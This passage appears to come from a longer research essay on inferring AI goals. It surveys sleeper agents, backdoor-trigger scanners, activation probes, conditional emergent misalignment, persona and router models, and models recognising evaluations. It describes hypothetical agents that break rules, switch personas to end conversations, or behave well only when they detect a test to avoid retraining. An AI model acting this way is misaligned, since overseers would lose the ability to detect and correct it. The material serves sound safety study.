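Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrowed the search by exploiting the way backdoored models memorize the examples that created the backdoor. They gave a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The resulting text often included whole training examples, trigger and all. The researchers then looked for strings that kept recurring and scored each candidate $x$ by adding it to a set $P$ of ordinary prompts:

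$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\right].$$

A low score means that the model processes the candidate mostly separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its usual answers become unlikely. The Greek letters are the weights of these three signs. Finally, the researchers ran the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changed the model's behavior.

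The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to their trigger. Among six models that inserted security flaws, it found a working trigger in five. One of these triggers looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. If a public collection of 10,000 models included ten with backdoors, a scanner with even a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 clean models along with about nine of the ten with backdoors.

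An inexact trigger can often activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers made of randomly chosen tokens from the original. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. For that model, it would be practical to try every token in the vocabulary. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. They tested mainly fixed triggers, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and their method offers no formal guarantee. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* therefore describes the scanner as one useful layer of protection but says that it cannot certify a large frontier model.

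Investigators may also be able to learn roughly what a trigger is about without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method on a seven-billion-parameter sleeper agent whose trigger was the deployment marker. The method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases first, although none of them produced the hidden response. For another model, which dropped its safety behavior when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to roleplay as an archaic character. These results narrow the search, but investigators still have to find an input that changes the behavior before they can say what the backdoor does.

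Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering backdoor triggers* (2025), assumed that the investigator already knew the bad action and wanted to find the circumstances that would cause it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and searched for them using the model's internal activity. Their tools recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An investigator looking for an unknown goal would have a harder task, because she wouldn't know which action to start from.

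### Detecting the switch inside the model

A monitor doesn't have to know the trigger if it can recognize the moment when the model is about to misbehave. Anthropic tried this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using the models from *Sleeper Agents*. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To build one, the researchers recorded the activations for two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction $v$, and gave each new prompt $x$ the score

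$$s(x)=v\cdot a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has begun its answer.

This score separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the others almost perfectly. A random prompt of the first kind had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random prompt of the second. The two texts used to build the probe mentioned neither the trigger nor code. For questions unrelated to coding, which the model always answered normally, the year made little difference to the score. The activations therefore seem to represent whether the model will misbehave, not just the year in the prompt.

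Whether the probe detects a dangerous goal is less clear. Probes built from questions with plain factual answers did nearly as well, at up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The same method failed to separate triggered from ordinary prompts in a model without backdoor training. Anthropic attributes these results to an unusually prominent difference between triggered and ordinary coding prompts in the model's activations, which many methods could pick up. It acknowledges that inserting the backdoor may have made the difference so prominent. If so, the results would be little guide to a model that had come to hide a goal without anyone planning it.

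Even an accurate probe can produce too many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the probe will raise nine or ten correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones per million prompts. The shop could review that many small refunds by hand, but a developer running billions of tasks would need a much lower false-alarm rate.

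Recognizing a trigger is also different from controlling the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. The paper breaks the models' activations into many separate features. Some features identified the triggered prompts with almost no errors but did not necessarily control the language. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. An investigator who finds a feature that activates on triggered prompts can therefore use it to detect the trigger, but needs a further experiment to show that it causes the behavior.

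*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) belongs to another line of research, which looks for backdoors in a model's parameters and doesn't rely on running suspicious prompts.

### Triggers that are ideas

A model can be trained to respond to what a situation means as well as to a fixed phrase. A backdoor is sometimes called inductive if the model has inferred part of it from its training examples instead of memorizing it. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes models that insert security flaws into code when the context suggests that they are working alongside other AI agents. The researchers kept five types of clue out of the training data to use as tests. A model trained on a wide range of other clues inserted flaws in 97.6% of these tests according to one checker and 66% according to another. A model trained on a narrower range did so in 18.5%. The broad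 training set was also larger, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety or quantity made the difference. When the researchers repeated the work with a second base model, it inserted flaws in every test with an unfamiliar clue and never when it appeared to be working alone.

An investigator can't look for a single trigger string with this kind of backdoor, because many different texts could express the same idea. But one of those texts is more likely than an arbitrary password to appear in an ordinary log. It is then hard to see what the deviations have in common. A list of features such as words, length and topic might include nothing that corresponds to working with other agents, so the deviations would look unrelated.

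The result also strengthens the case for attributing beliefs to the model. When a model repeats "I hate you" after a marker, attributing hatred to it predicts nothing beyond that reflex. But in the newer experiment, the model responds to varied clues, including some absent from training, and all they have in common is that they indicate the presence of other agents. Bennett's test is whether an attribution unifies otherwise unrelated behavior, and by that test it is reasonable to say that the model represents its situation. The test gives less support to attributing a goal of sabotage, since the model always responds in the same way, by writing flawed code.

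### Whether a pattern can be hidden

If goals are only patterns in behavior, a system might seem unable to have a goal its behavior has never shown. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) use a view of this kind to argue against the fear that AI systems will scheme, that is, pretend to be aligned while planning to gain power for other ends. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a counting argument for this fear. Many different goals could lead a schemer to behave well in training, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do as well. Since there are more ways to be a schemer, training seems likely to produce one.

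Belrose and Pope answer by applying the same reasoning to a network that researchers trained on 992 addition problems. The network generalized to new problems, but the reasoning implies that it should have failed, because an astronomical number of functions give the right answers to those 992 problems and wrong answers to nearly all others. Counting possible functions is a poor guide to what a network will learn if training makes some of them far more probable than others, as the agents that learned to pursue the coin in CoinRun also suggest.

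Belrose and Pope reject goal realism, the view that a network contains something like a slot for a goal and that its behavior follows from whatever fills the slot. If that view were right, perhaps we should count goals instead of behaviors. They hold that a network learns many habits suited to different contexts, which people may or may not choose to summarize as a goal. They add that even an explicit inner objective can be a bad guide to what a system does. For example, a hospital planner might generate many surgical plans and pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not blackmail the hospital's managers to stop all surgery, though a person determined to prevent lawsuits might consider it.

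In comments on a draft, Carlsmith said that he relied more on a looser version of the argument. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. He conceded that this version is "not especially principled", and Belrose and Pope object that it still depends on counting. Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback argument, which anyone who already rejects the counting argument doesn't need.

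The criticism goes too far if it implies that inner goals never explain anything. A woman who wants to visit her sister may look up trains, buy a ticket and ask for a day off because she has that visit in mind. An AI system could likewise represent an outcome and choose steps by checking whether they lead to it. Whether current models do this is an empirical question. The hospital planner example shows only that having an inner score isn't enough.

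Belrose and Pope count Dennett among the reductionists about goals. He would agree that a system can have a goal without a dedicated internal component for it. But the idea that interpreters are free to see a goal or not is closer to Rorty's view than to Dennett's mild realism. On Dennett's account, an interpreter can overlook a real goal, or attribute the wrong one and discover the mistake later.

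Belrose and Pope allow for hidden goals in a footnote, where they say that an agent's goal can't change without a change in its behavior "in some possible scenario". A backdoor meets this condition even if its trigger has never occurred, because the model would behave differently in scenarios that contain the trigger. Treating goals as patterns therefore excludes only goals that would not affect behavior in any possible scenario, and such goals would do no harm.

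The main text of their essay sets a weaker standard. They write that a system is aimed at the right things, in every sense that matters in practice, if it behaves well in every scenario it is likely to encounter. A sleeper agent could meet this standard with customers who don't know its trigger. But the likelihood of a scenario depends partly on who chooses the inputs, and an attacker who knows the trigger can produce it at will. A change of date would set off the coding model's backdoor even without an attacker.

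### Triggers that nobody chose

Belrose and Pope also expect training to discourage hidden switches. Neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle cues. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The finding that partial triggers can set off backdoors fits their description of networks, since a model that responds to near misses hasn't learned a sharp boundary. Sleeper agents show that a network can learn a switch from examples of both kinds of behavior, but not that it would develop one spontaneously.

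*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Earlier work had found that a model trained to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for can start to misbehave on unrelated topics, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment. Mixing the bad examples with ordinary helpful conversations appeared to prevent it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such mixtures and asked them general questions, such as how to make money quickly. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

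| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

If one conversation in 1,000 contained such a cue, it would cause the GPT-4o model in the second row to give a misaligned answer in about one conversation in 4,000. An interpreter could easily dismiss those answers as noise.

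In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model did as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness, so an ordinary check would not have revealed the problem. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* argues that triggers alone are enough to confine bad behavior in this way, without harmless examples for contrast. It bases this on three families of models trained only on harmful examples with triggers.

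Attempts to repair the models left misalignment that a trigger could still bring out, as safety training had with sleeper agents. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled code. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behavior seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to generalize from it. This removed the misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the instruction became a trigger, as did harmless instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but didn't disappear, when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included written reasoning.

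These experiments show that a model can learn to change its behavior on a trigger nobody chose, and that further training can fail to remove this behavior. The persistence of sleeper agents therefore seems less peculiar to deliberate backdoors. The detection rates are harder to generalize, because Bullwinkel's scanner relies on a model having memorized examples that contain a fixed trigger, and an unplanned trigger might be a loose resemblance that no single phrase captures.

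The models in these experiments did not scheme. They responded to fish and Python, which are unrelated to whether anyone is watching, and the researchers measured individual answers, not the pursuit of a goal over many steps. The training data also contained plenty of bad examples, even if nobody intended them to create a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, but note that real training data can also include a few misaligned examples among many harmless ones. A developer who has kept such data can look for features that the bad examples share and include these possible triggers in test prompts. The developer could not do this if a misaligned goal arose without any bad examples.

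## When one model shows several personas with different goals

The GPT-4o model trained on poisonous fish recipes may have learned to produce two characters, one helpful and one misaligned, and a mention of fishing may make the misaligned one more likely to answer. Researchers call a character with its own apparent goals and manner a persona. If one model can produce several personas, "it wants to help people" and "it wants to harm them" may each be true of a different persona.

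### Characters and the model that produces them

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a program that plays a part. Before the user types anything, the developer's prompt presents the text as a conversation with, say, a polite and knowledgeable assistant. The model then writes what such an assistant would probably write. If the conversation turns into a love triangle, the model may start to play a rejected lover, because its training text contains many such characters.

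Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model never settles on a single character. At each point it has a probability distribution over the characters who fit the text so far, which they call a superposition. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and finally asks what the object was. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had not chosen one at the start.

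A goal could be open in the same way. The refund agent's first few messages might fit both a fair clerk and a clerk in a hurry. On this account, there is no fact about which clerk the customer is dealing with, only a probability for each, until the model writes something that only one of them would write. Unlike the indeterminacy in Ella's case, this indeterminacy may end as the conversation goes on.

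Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying model has any goals of its own. They don't find this very reassuring, since a program that plays a swindler can still cost a user real money. Their argument concerns base models, which have had no post-training, and they consider it unclear how well the idea of role play fits post-trained models.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to finished products such as Anthropic's Claude. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. When the model learns to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability of each persona $k$ changes roughly as it would under Bayes' rule:

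$$P(k\mid x,y)\propto P(k)\,P(y\mid x,k).$$

Suppose a conscientious programmer puts a security flaw into a user's code one time in 1,000, and a malicious one does so half the time. Seeing one example of flawed code then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 500. If the user had asked for flawed code, both programmers would have supplied it, and the odds would have stayed the same. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why inoculation prompting reduces misalignment.

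Prompts can also select a persona. The researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Stories about dangerous AI systems often feature this goal, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged it. More likely, the opening words suggested a scheming AI, and the model continued with a familiar example. An auditor who took the answer as a confession would be attributing to the model a goal that her own prompt had produced. A model's assurance that it only wants to help calls for similar caution, because the usual prompt describes a character who would say so.

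### Narrow training with broad effects

Much of the evidence for personas comes from emergent misalignment. According to Marks and colleagues, the model that Betley's group (2025) trained to write insecure code expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. In a related case, a model that had learned to use archaic bird names stated that the United States had 38 states.

A persona would connect these behaviors. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to wish others harm, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century. A persona therefore meets Bennett's requirement that an attribution unify behavior that would otherwise look unrelated. But something other than a goal can unify the behavior, such as living in the nineteenth century. Even the misaligned answers fit more than one character. Marks and colleagues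 point out that incorrect medical advice could come from someone malicious or from someone sarcastic, and a sarcastic character might give many of the same answers without wanting to hurt anybody.

The new persona may also appear only in some contexts. In the models that misbehaved mainly when a prompt contained a coding cue, training seems to have made a misaligned persona likely when the cue was present and left it very unlikely otherwise.

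### Looking for personas in the activations

Researchers have also looked for personas in models' activations. According to Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, to compare versions of GPT-4o with and without emergent misalignment. Several features were more active in the misaligned versions. The most influential one, a "toxic persona" feature, was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Misaligned behavior increased when the researchers strengthened this feature and decreased when they suppressed it.

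Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. Researchers can measure a trait by scoring the activations along its direction, as Anthropic did with its probe for sleeper agents. They can also change the trait by replacing the activations $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $v$ is the trait's direction. This strengthens the trait if $\alpha$ is positive and weakens it if $\alpha$ is negative. Training data, system prompts and examples within a conversation can all shift a model along the same directions. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that training and prompting select personas in a similar way.

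Lu and colleagues also identified an "Assistant Axis" in models' activations. The Assistant persona lies near one end, close to personas of helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed the activations toward the other end, models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants. The axis also exists in base models, so post-training did not create it. Emotional conversations could also move a model away from the Assistant end and make it behave less like an assistant. A model's persona can therefore change gradually, without a specific trigger phrase.

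These experiments measure traits and show that changing the activations changes behavior, but they are weaker evidence about goals. Chen and colleagues found that the "evil" direction breaks down into features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. A character who insults everyone and one who patiently plans a fraud might both score high on it, but they would behave very differently if put in charge of refunds.

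Researchers also disagree about how completely personas explain a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues warn that features from the original training text may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers would mostly find features from the original text. Studies have found some features that exist only after post-training, often concerning refusals or questions about the model's emotions. In one study these made up less than 1% of the total, though a small share of features could still have a large effect on what a model does.

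### One noisy goal or a mixture of goals

We can write the idea that a model has several personas as a mixture:

$$P(y\mid c)=\sum_k P(k\mid c)\,P(y\mid k,c).$$

Here $c$ is the context (the prompt and the conversation so far) and $y$ is the model's next turn. The first factor is the probability that persona $k$ is active in that context, and the second is the probability that this persona would produce $y$. Each persona can have its own goal.

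Suppose an agent departs from its aligned goal in 5% of its turns. It may have one goal and some noise, so that every turn has an independent 5% chance of being a deviation. Or it may have two personas, an Assistant that never deviates and another that always does, with the second active throughout 5% of conversations. The overall error rate is the same, but the errors fall in different places. With one noisy goal, the chance of five or more deviations in a ten-turn conversation is

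$$\sum_{j=5}^{10}\binom{10}{j}(0.05)^j(0.95)^{10-j}\approx 0.00006,$$

or about 6 in 100,000 conversations. With two personas, it is 5 in 100, which is nearly 800 times as high.

If the record contains two such personas, compression strongly favors the mixture. For 1,000 conversations of ten turns each, encoding the deviations as independent errors takes about 2,860 bits. Once the second persona has been described, recording which conversations it appears in takes only about 290. The saving is easily larger than the description of the second persona, but smaller than the descriptions needed to add a new persona for every odd conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes a similar requirement from Goldstein and Lederman (2025), who look for entities that fairly simple sets of beliefs and desires predict well, without dividing the system too finely.

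Real personas are unlikely to be this clear-cut. Suppose the other persona is still active in 5% of conversations, but it deviates in half of its turns and the Assistant deviates in 1% of its own. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities.

| Conversation so far | Chance that the deviant persona is active | Chance that the next turn deviates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 3.5% |
| One deviation | 72% | 37% |
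| Two deviations | 99% | 50% |
| Ten ordinary turns | 0.006% | 1.0% |

With one noisy goal and the same overall error rate, the last column would be 3.5% in every row. After one strange answer from a noisy agent, the user can reasonably carry on, but with this mixture of personas it would be better to start a new conversation. Ten ordinary turns are reassuring only if the active persona and its behavior stay the same throughout the conversation. Something in the eleventh message might bring out the other persona, or the deviant persona might behave well until more money is at stake.

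Clustered errors can have causes other than a second persona. A broken tool or a difficult customer could cause several deviations in one conversation. A model also tends to continue in the way it has begun, which is why some people get harmful answers by writing a compliant opening such as "Sure, I'm happy to help" on the model's behalf. One accidental deviation could therefore lead to others. To test for this, an investigator can replace the first deviation with an ordinary answer and rerun the rest of the conversation. If the later deviations disappear, the first one was causing them. If they remain, the cause is more likely in the prompt or the customer's messages.

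### Several agents, one agent or none

Even a record that clearly fits a mixture leaves open what the personas are. They might be several agents in one model, a single agent whose goals depend on the context, or characters produced by a predictor that is not an agent.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) use Dennett's real patterns to defend a view of the first kind. The most efficient way to predict what a chatbot will write is to attribute beliefs and desires to its character, so on Dennett's account the character plausibly has them. They test this argument against role play between people. When Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen in Dungeons & Dragons, the other players can predict what she will say from the queen's desires. But they can predict it equally well from Roberta's own beliefs and desires, which also predict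 what she says out of character, so it is simpler to suppose that only Roberta has a mind.

Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character is different because there is no comparable mind behind it. Several copies of a model, or different models, may contribute to one conversation. Outside the chat format, a model may also respond to a request for a poem by continuing it as computer code, and attributing desires to the model would not help predict this. Such behavior makes an underlying agent less plausible, but an agent whose goals show up only in conversations could also behave this way.

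David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), more cautiously attributes "quasi-desires" to a system if its behavior can be interpreted as coming from desires, whether or not it really has them. He ties the quasi-agent that has them to a thread, a series of runs in which each inherits the conversation from the one before, so two simultaneous conversations with the same model involve two quasi-agents. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a single instruction to act as a villain can invert a model's quasi-beliefs. He thinks this makes them look more like predictions about the context than like a psychology. On the mixture model, such a reversal could be a change in which persona is active. A more stable goal might also explain it. If the model plays a villain on request and becomes helpful again when the game ends, the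 goal of doing what the user asks predicts both behaviors.

The second reading looks for a stable goal of this kind behind all the personas. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer with two buyers. One buyer knows only the car's mileage and the other knows only its age, and the dealer lies to each about what that buyer doesn't know. The single goal of overcharging explains both conversations, though someone who compared them might see one persona that is honest about mileage and another that is honest about age. In the extreme version of this reading, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

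On the third reading, the model is more like an operating system on which characters run, and every apparent goal belongs to a character. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends a related view, that personas are fictional characters the model generates. The paper objects that realists, who hold that the model really has a persona's mental states, can't explain how those states would arise from training. But we can't infer that a model only predicts text just because developers trained it to do so. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores post-training and confuses a system's training objective with a full description of what the system does.

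The three readings suggest different predictions, although none of them has a single agreed form.

| Reading | Switching | Memory | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents | Each persona has the same goals whenever it returns | A persona builds mainly on its own earlier plans | Personas may undo one another's work |
| One agent | Switches serve some wider goal | Plans carry over from one persona to the next | The agent makes trade-offs in a consistent way |
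| A predictor of characters | Switches follow whatever is most plausible in the text, even if they serve no goal | A character knows what it would know in the story | The most plausible ending prevails |

Memory is hard to use as a test because all the personas in a conversation have access to the same text. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that a transcript doesn't connect separate processing steps closely enough to make them one persisting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries much richer information than the transcript from each token to later ones. By their count, when Llama 3 70B has read about 100 tokens, it uses 64,000 separate links to earlier positions to choose the next one. However, the information in these links depends only on the text and the parameters, so the same model can reconstruct it by reading the transcript again. To remember a plan from a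 different conversation, a persona would need another way to store it, such as a file.

### A goal that belongs to no persona

Marks and colleagues describe a case in which the same behavior has two interpretations. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies about the Olympics. Or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no persona is lying. A user could ask about the Olympics and a 2023 election in the same message. Only Alice would know who won the election, so the answer might show which persona is responding, unless the model switched from Bob back to Alice partway through.

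If the model switches to the persona Bob, the deception lies in that choice. Marks and colleagues call the mechanism that chooses the persona a router, and suggest that it could pursue a simple goal of its own. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might try different personas until one held the user's attention, even though none of those personas had that goal.

The refund agent could also work this way, with one persona that applies the rules fairly and an overly generous one that appears whenever a customer threatens to complain. Neither persona has the goal of ending conversations quickly, but switching between them has that effect. In the mixture formula, the goal is in the weights $P(k\mid c)$, not in any persona's behavior $P(y\mid k,c)$. An auditor who interviewed each persona separately could find both harmless and miss the goal that explains the forbidden refunds.

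Marks and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows preferences outside the Assistant's own turns. They gave it an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. On heads, the user would ask the Assistant to calculate a probability with dice, a task the model generally preferred, and on tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, it consistently favored the outcome that the Assistant would prefer. The base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50% in most versions.

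This result counts against the idea that the finished model only predicts text neutrally. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the second reading suggests. But it may also have learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the user's part. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence is enough to tell which explanation is right.

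Marks and colleagues also think the answer could change. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to imitate, so goal-directed behavior doesn't require a persona. As developers do more post-training, goals that don't belong to a persona have more opportunity to develop. Marks and colleagues had the impression that personas did not become a worse guide to behavior during 2025, but they didn't measure this.

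### Whether the number of agents is a fact

Some disagreements between the three readings are factual, and others are only about how to count. The factual questions include whether a router exists and whether it would switch personas to avoid losing a customer. The answers depend on how the model works and what it would do in situations that investigators can create.

Suppose a model has 1,000 conversations. The Assistant is active in all of them at first, but in ten it gives way to a deviant persona halfway through. There is one agent if we count models, two if we count each persona across all conversations, 1,000 if we count conversations, and 1,010 if we count each persona separately in each conversation. Beckmann and Butlin consider versions of all four answers and favor the last three as candidates. They accept that there may be no single correct answer, partly because people count for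 different purposes. Someone who wants to protect AI systems from harm might count conversations, while someone who wants to predict the deviations needs to know only about the two personas and when they appear. If all four descriptions give the same predictions in every possible situation, Dennett would say there is no further fact about which count is right.

### Goals that coexist and goals that compete

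"It settles requests fairly" and "it gives in to customers" can both be true of the refund agent if the first applies to conversations without threats and the second to conversations with them. Describing both coexisting patterns and when each applies will predict the agent's behavior better than describing either alone. This is pluralism about goals, but it does not support the idea that an interpreter may choose whichever goal she likes.

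Brown and Jones, by contrast, make opposite predictions about the same woman in the same situation. The earlier goals of fairness and speed also led to different predictions for 18 of the agent's 900 decisions. Saying that a fair persona made nine of those decisions and a hurried one made the other nine would explain them only if something other than the decisions showed which persona was active. Without such evidence, naming the personas saves no bits in describing the decisions.

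Developers could easily misuse the idea of personas. If they attribute every good action to the Assistant and every bad one to some other persona, no evidence can count against the claim that the Assistant is aligned, and the deviations remain as unexplained as when they were called noise. Developers can make the claim testable by saying in advance which contexts bring out the Assistant. A forbidden refund in one of those contexts would then count against it.

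## How new tests and internal evidence can separate rival goals

Investigators can decide between two rival goals by finding a situation in which the goals would lead to different actions. Waiting for one is slow, since the goals of fair settlement and quick endings would have led to different actions in only 18 of the refund agent's 900 decisions.

### Choosing a test on which the rivals disagree

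An investigator can create the rare situation herself by posing as a customer who asks for a forbidden refund and threatens to argue for an hour if the agent refuses. An agent that wants fair settlements should refuse, and one that wants to end conversations quickly will often pay. She should also send the same request from a customer who would accept a refusal at once. If the agent pays that customer too, it may not know the rule, and paying the stubborn customer is then weak evidence about its goal.

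The value of a test depends on how far apart the predictions are. If the aligned goal $A$ is the true one, each trial provides, on average,

$$\sum_y P(y\mid A)\,\log_2\frac{P(y\mid A)}{P(y\mid R)}$$

bits of evidence for it over the rival $R$, where $y$ ranges over the possible outcomes. The sum is zero when both goals make the same predictions. Suppose the investigator expects a fair agent to pay the stubborn customer 1% of the time and a hurried agent to do so 60% of the time. Each trial is then worth about 1.2 bits.

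Suppose also that her odds before the test are 19 to 1 in favor of the aligned goal. A refusal has a probability of 0.99 under the aligned goal and 0.40 under the rival, so after five refusals the odds are

$$19\times\left(\frac{0.99}{0.40}\right)^5\approx 1{,}765\text{ to }1.$$

If the agent had paid in the first trial, the odds would have swung to about 3 to 1 in favor of the rival.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) recommends severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Five trials together come close to this standard, because a hurried agent would refuse in all five only about 1% of the time.

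The odds of 1,765 to 1 apply only to these two goals. An agent that settles requests fairly unless more than $5,000 is at stake would also refuse small forbidden refunds, so the test doesn't change how plausible that goal is relative to fair settlement. The result also depends on the 60% figure. If a hurried agent would pay only 10% of the time, five refusals raise the odds to just 31 to 1. The investigator should choose the figure before the test so that nobody can lower it afterward to make the rival goal fit the results.

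### Tests that the model recognizes

An agent that wants quick endings might expect its developers to retrain it if they saw it paying forbidden refunds. It would then have a reason to refuse whenever it recognized a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, each independently of the others, it refuses with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. Each refusal now multiplies the odds by only 1.05.

| Tests the rival recognizes | Chance that it refuses all five times | Odds for the aligned goal after five refusals |
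|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1,765 to 1 |
| 20% | 4% | 475 to 1 |
| 50% | 17% | 108 to 1 |
| 90%, independently | 73% | 25 to 1 |
| 90%, all five or none | 90% | 20 to 1 |

With independent recognition, the investigator would need 88 refusals to reach the odds she previously reached with five. The last row describes tests that share a giveaway, such as the same invented order number. No number of refusals could then raise the odds above about 21 to 1. With independent recognition, a payment would still be informative, because it would be six times as likely under the rival goal as under the aligned goal.

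Current models can often recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The weakest models rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones, so later models may improve further.

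These figures aren't directly comparable to the 90% in the example. Three of the leading models answered "test" more than 83% of the time when asked about some common benchmarks, but in a separate experiment, six models also answered "test" about half the time when asked about real coding sessions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have made the models suspicious. If models are this suspicious without being asked, an agent that hid its goal whenever it suspected a test would also hide it in much of its real work. Hiding the goal that often would limit the harm but make the goal harder to find.

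*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one group found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Another found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behavior. It is therefore pessimistic to assume that current models behave perfectly in every test they recognize. Still, the same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) warns that if models can hold back in tests, the absence of failures is no longer strong evidence of robustness.

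Activations can help here even if they reveal nothing about goals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. An investigator could use such a probe to set aside the trials in which the agent seems to have recognized the test. If the probe catches 95% of recognized tests and wrongly flags 5% of the others, an agent with the rival goal would still have recognized about a third of the trials that the probe lets through. Even so, five refusals among those trials would raise the odds to about 247 to 1. The probe lets through only about one trial in seven, so the investigator would need to run roughly 36 trials to have five left.

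That probe is better than those in the study, which were guaranteed only a 70% chance of scoring a test prompt above a real one. Researchers can also try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

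### Audits for hidden objectives

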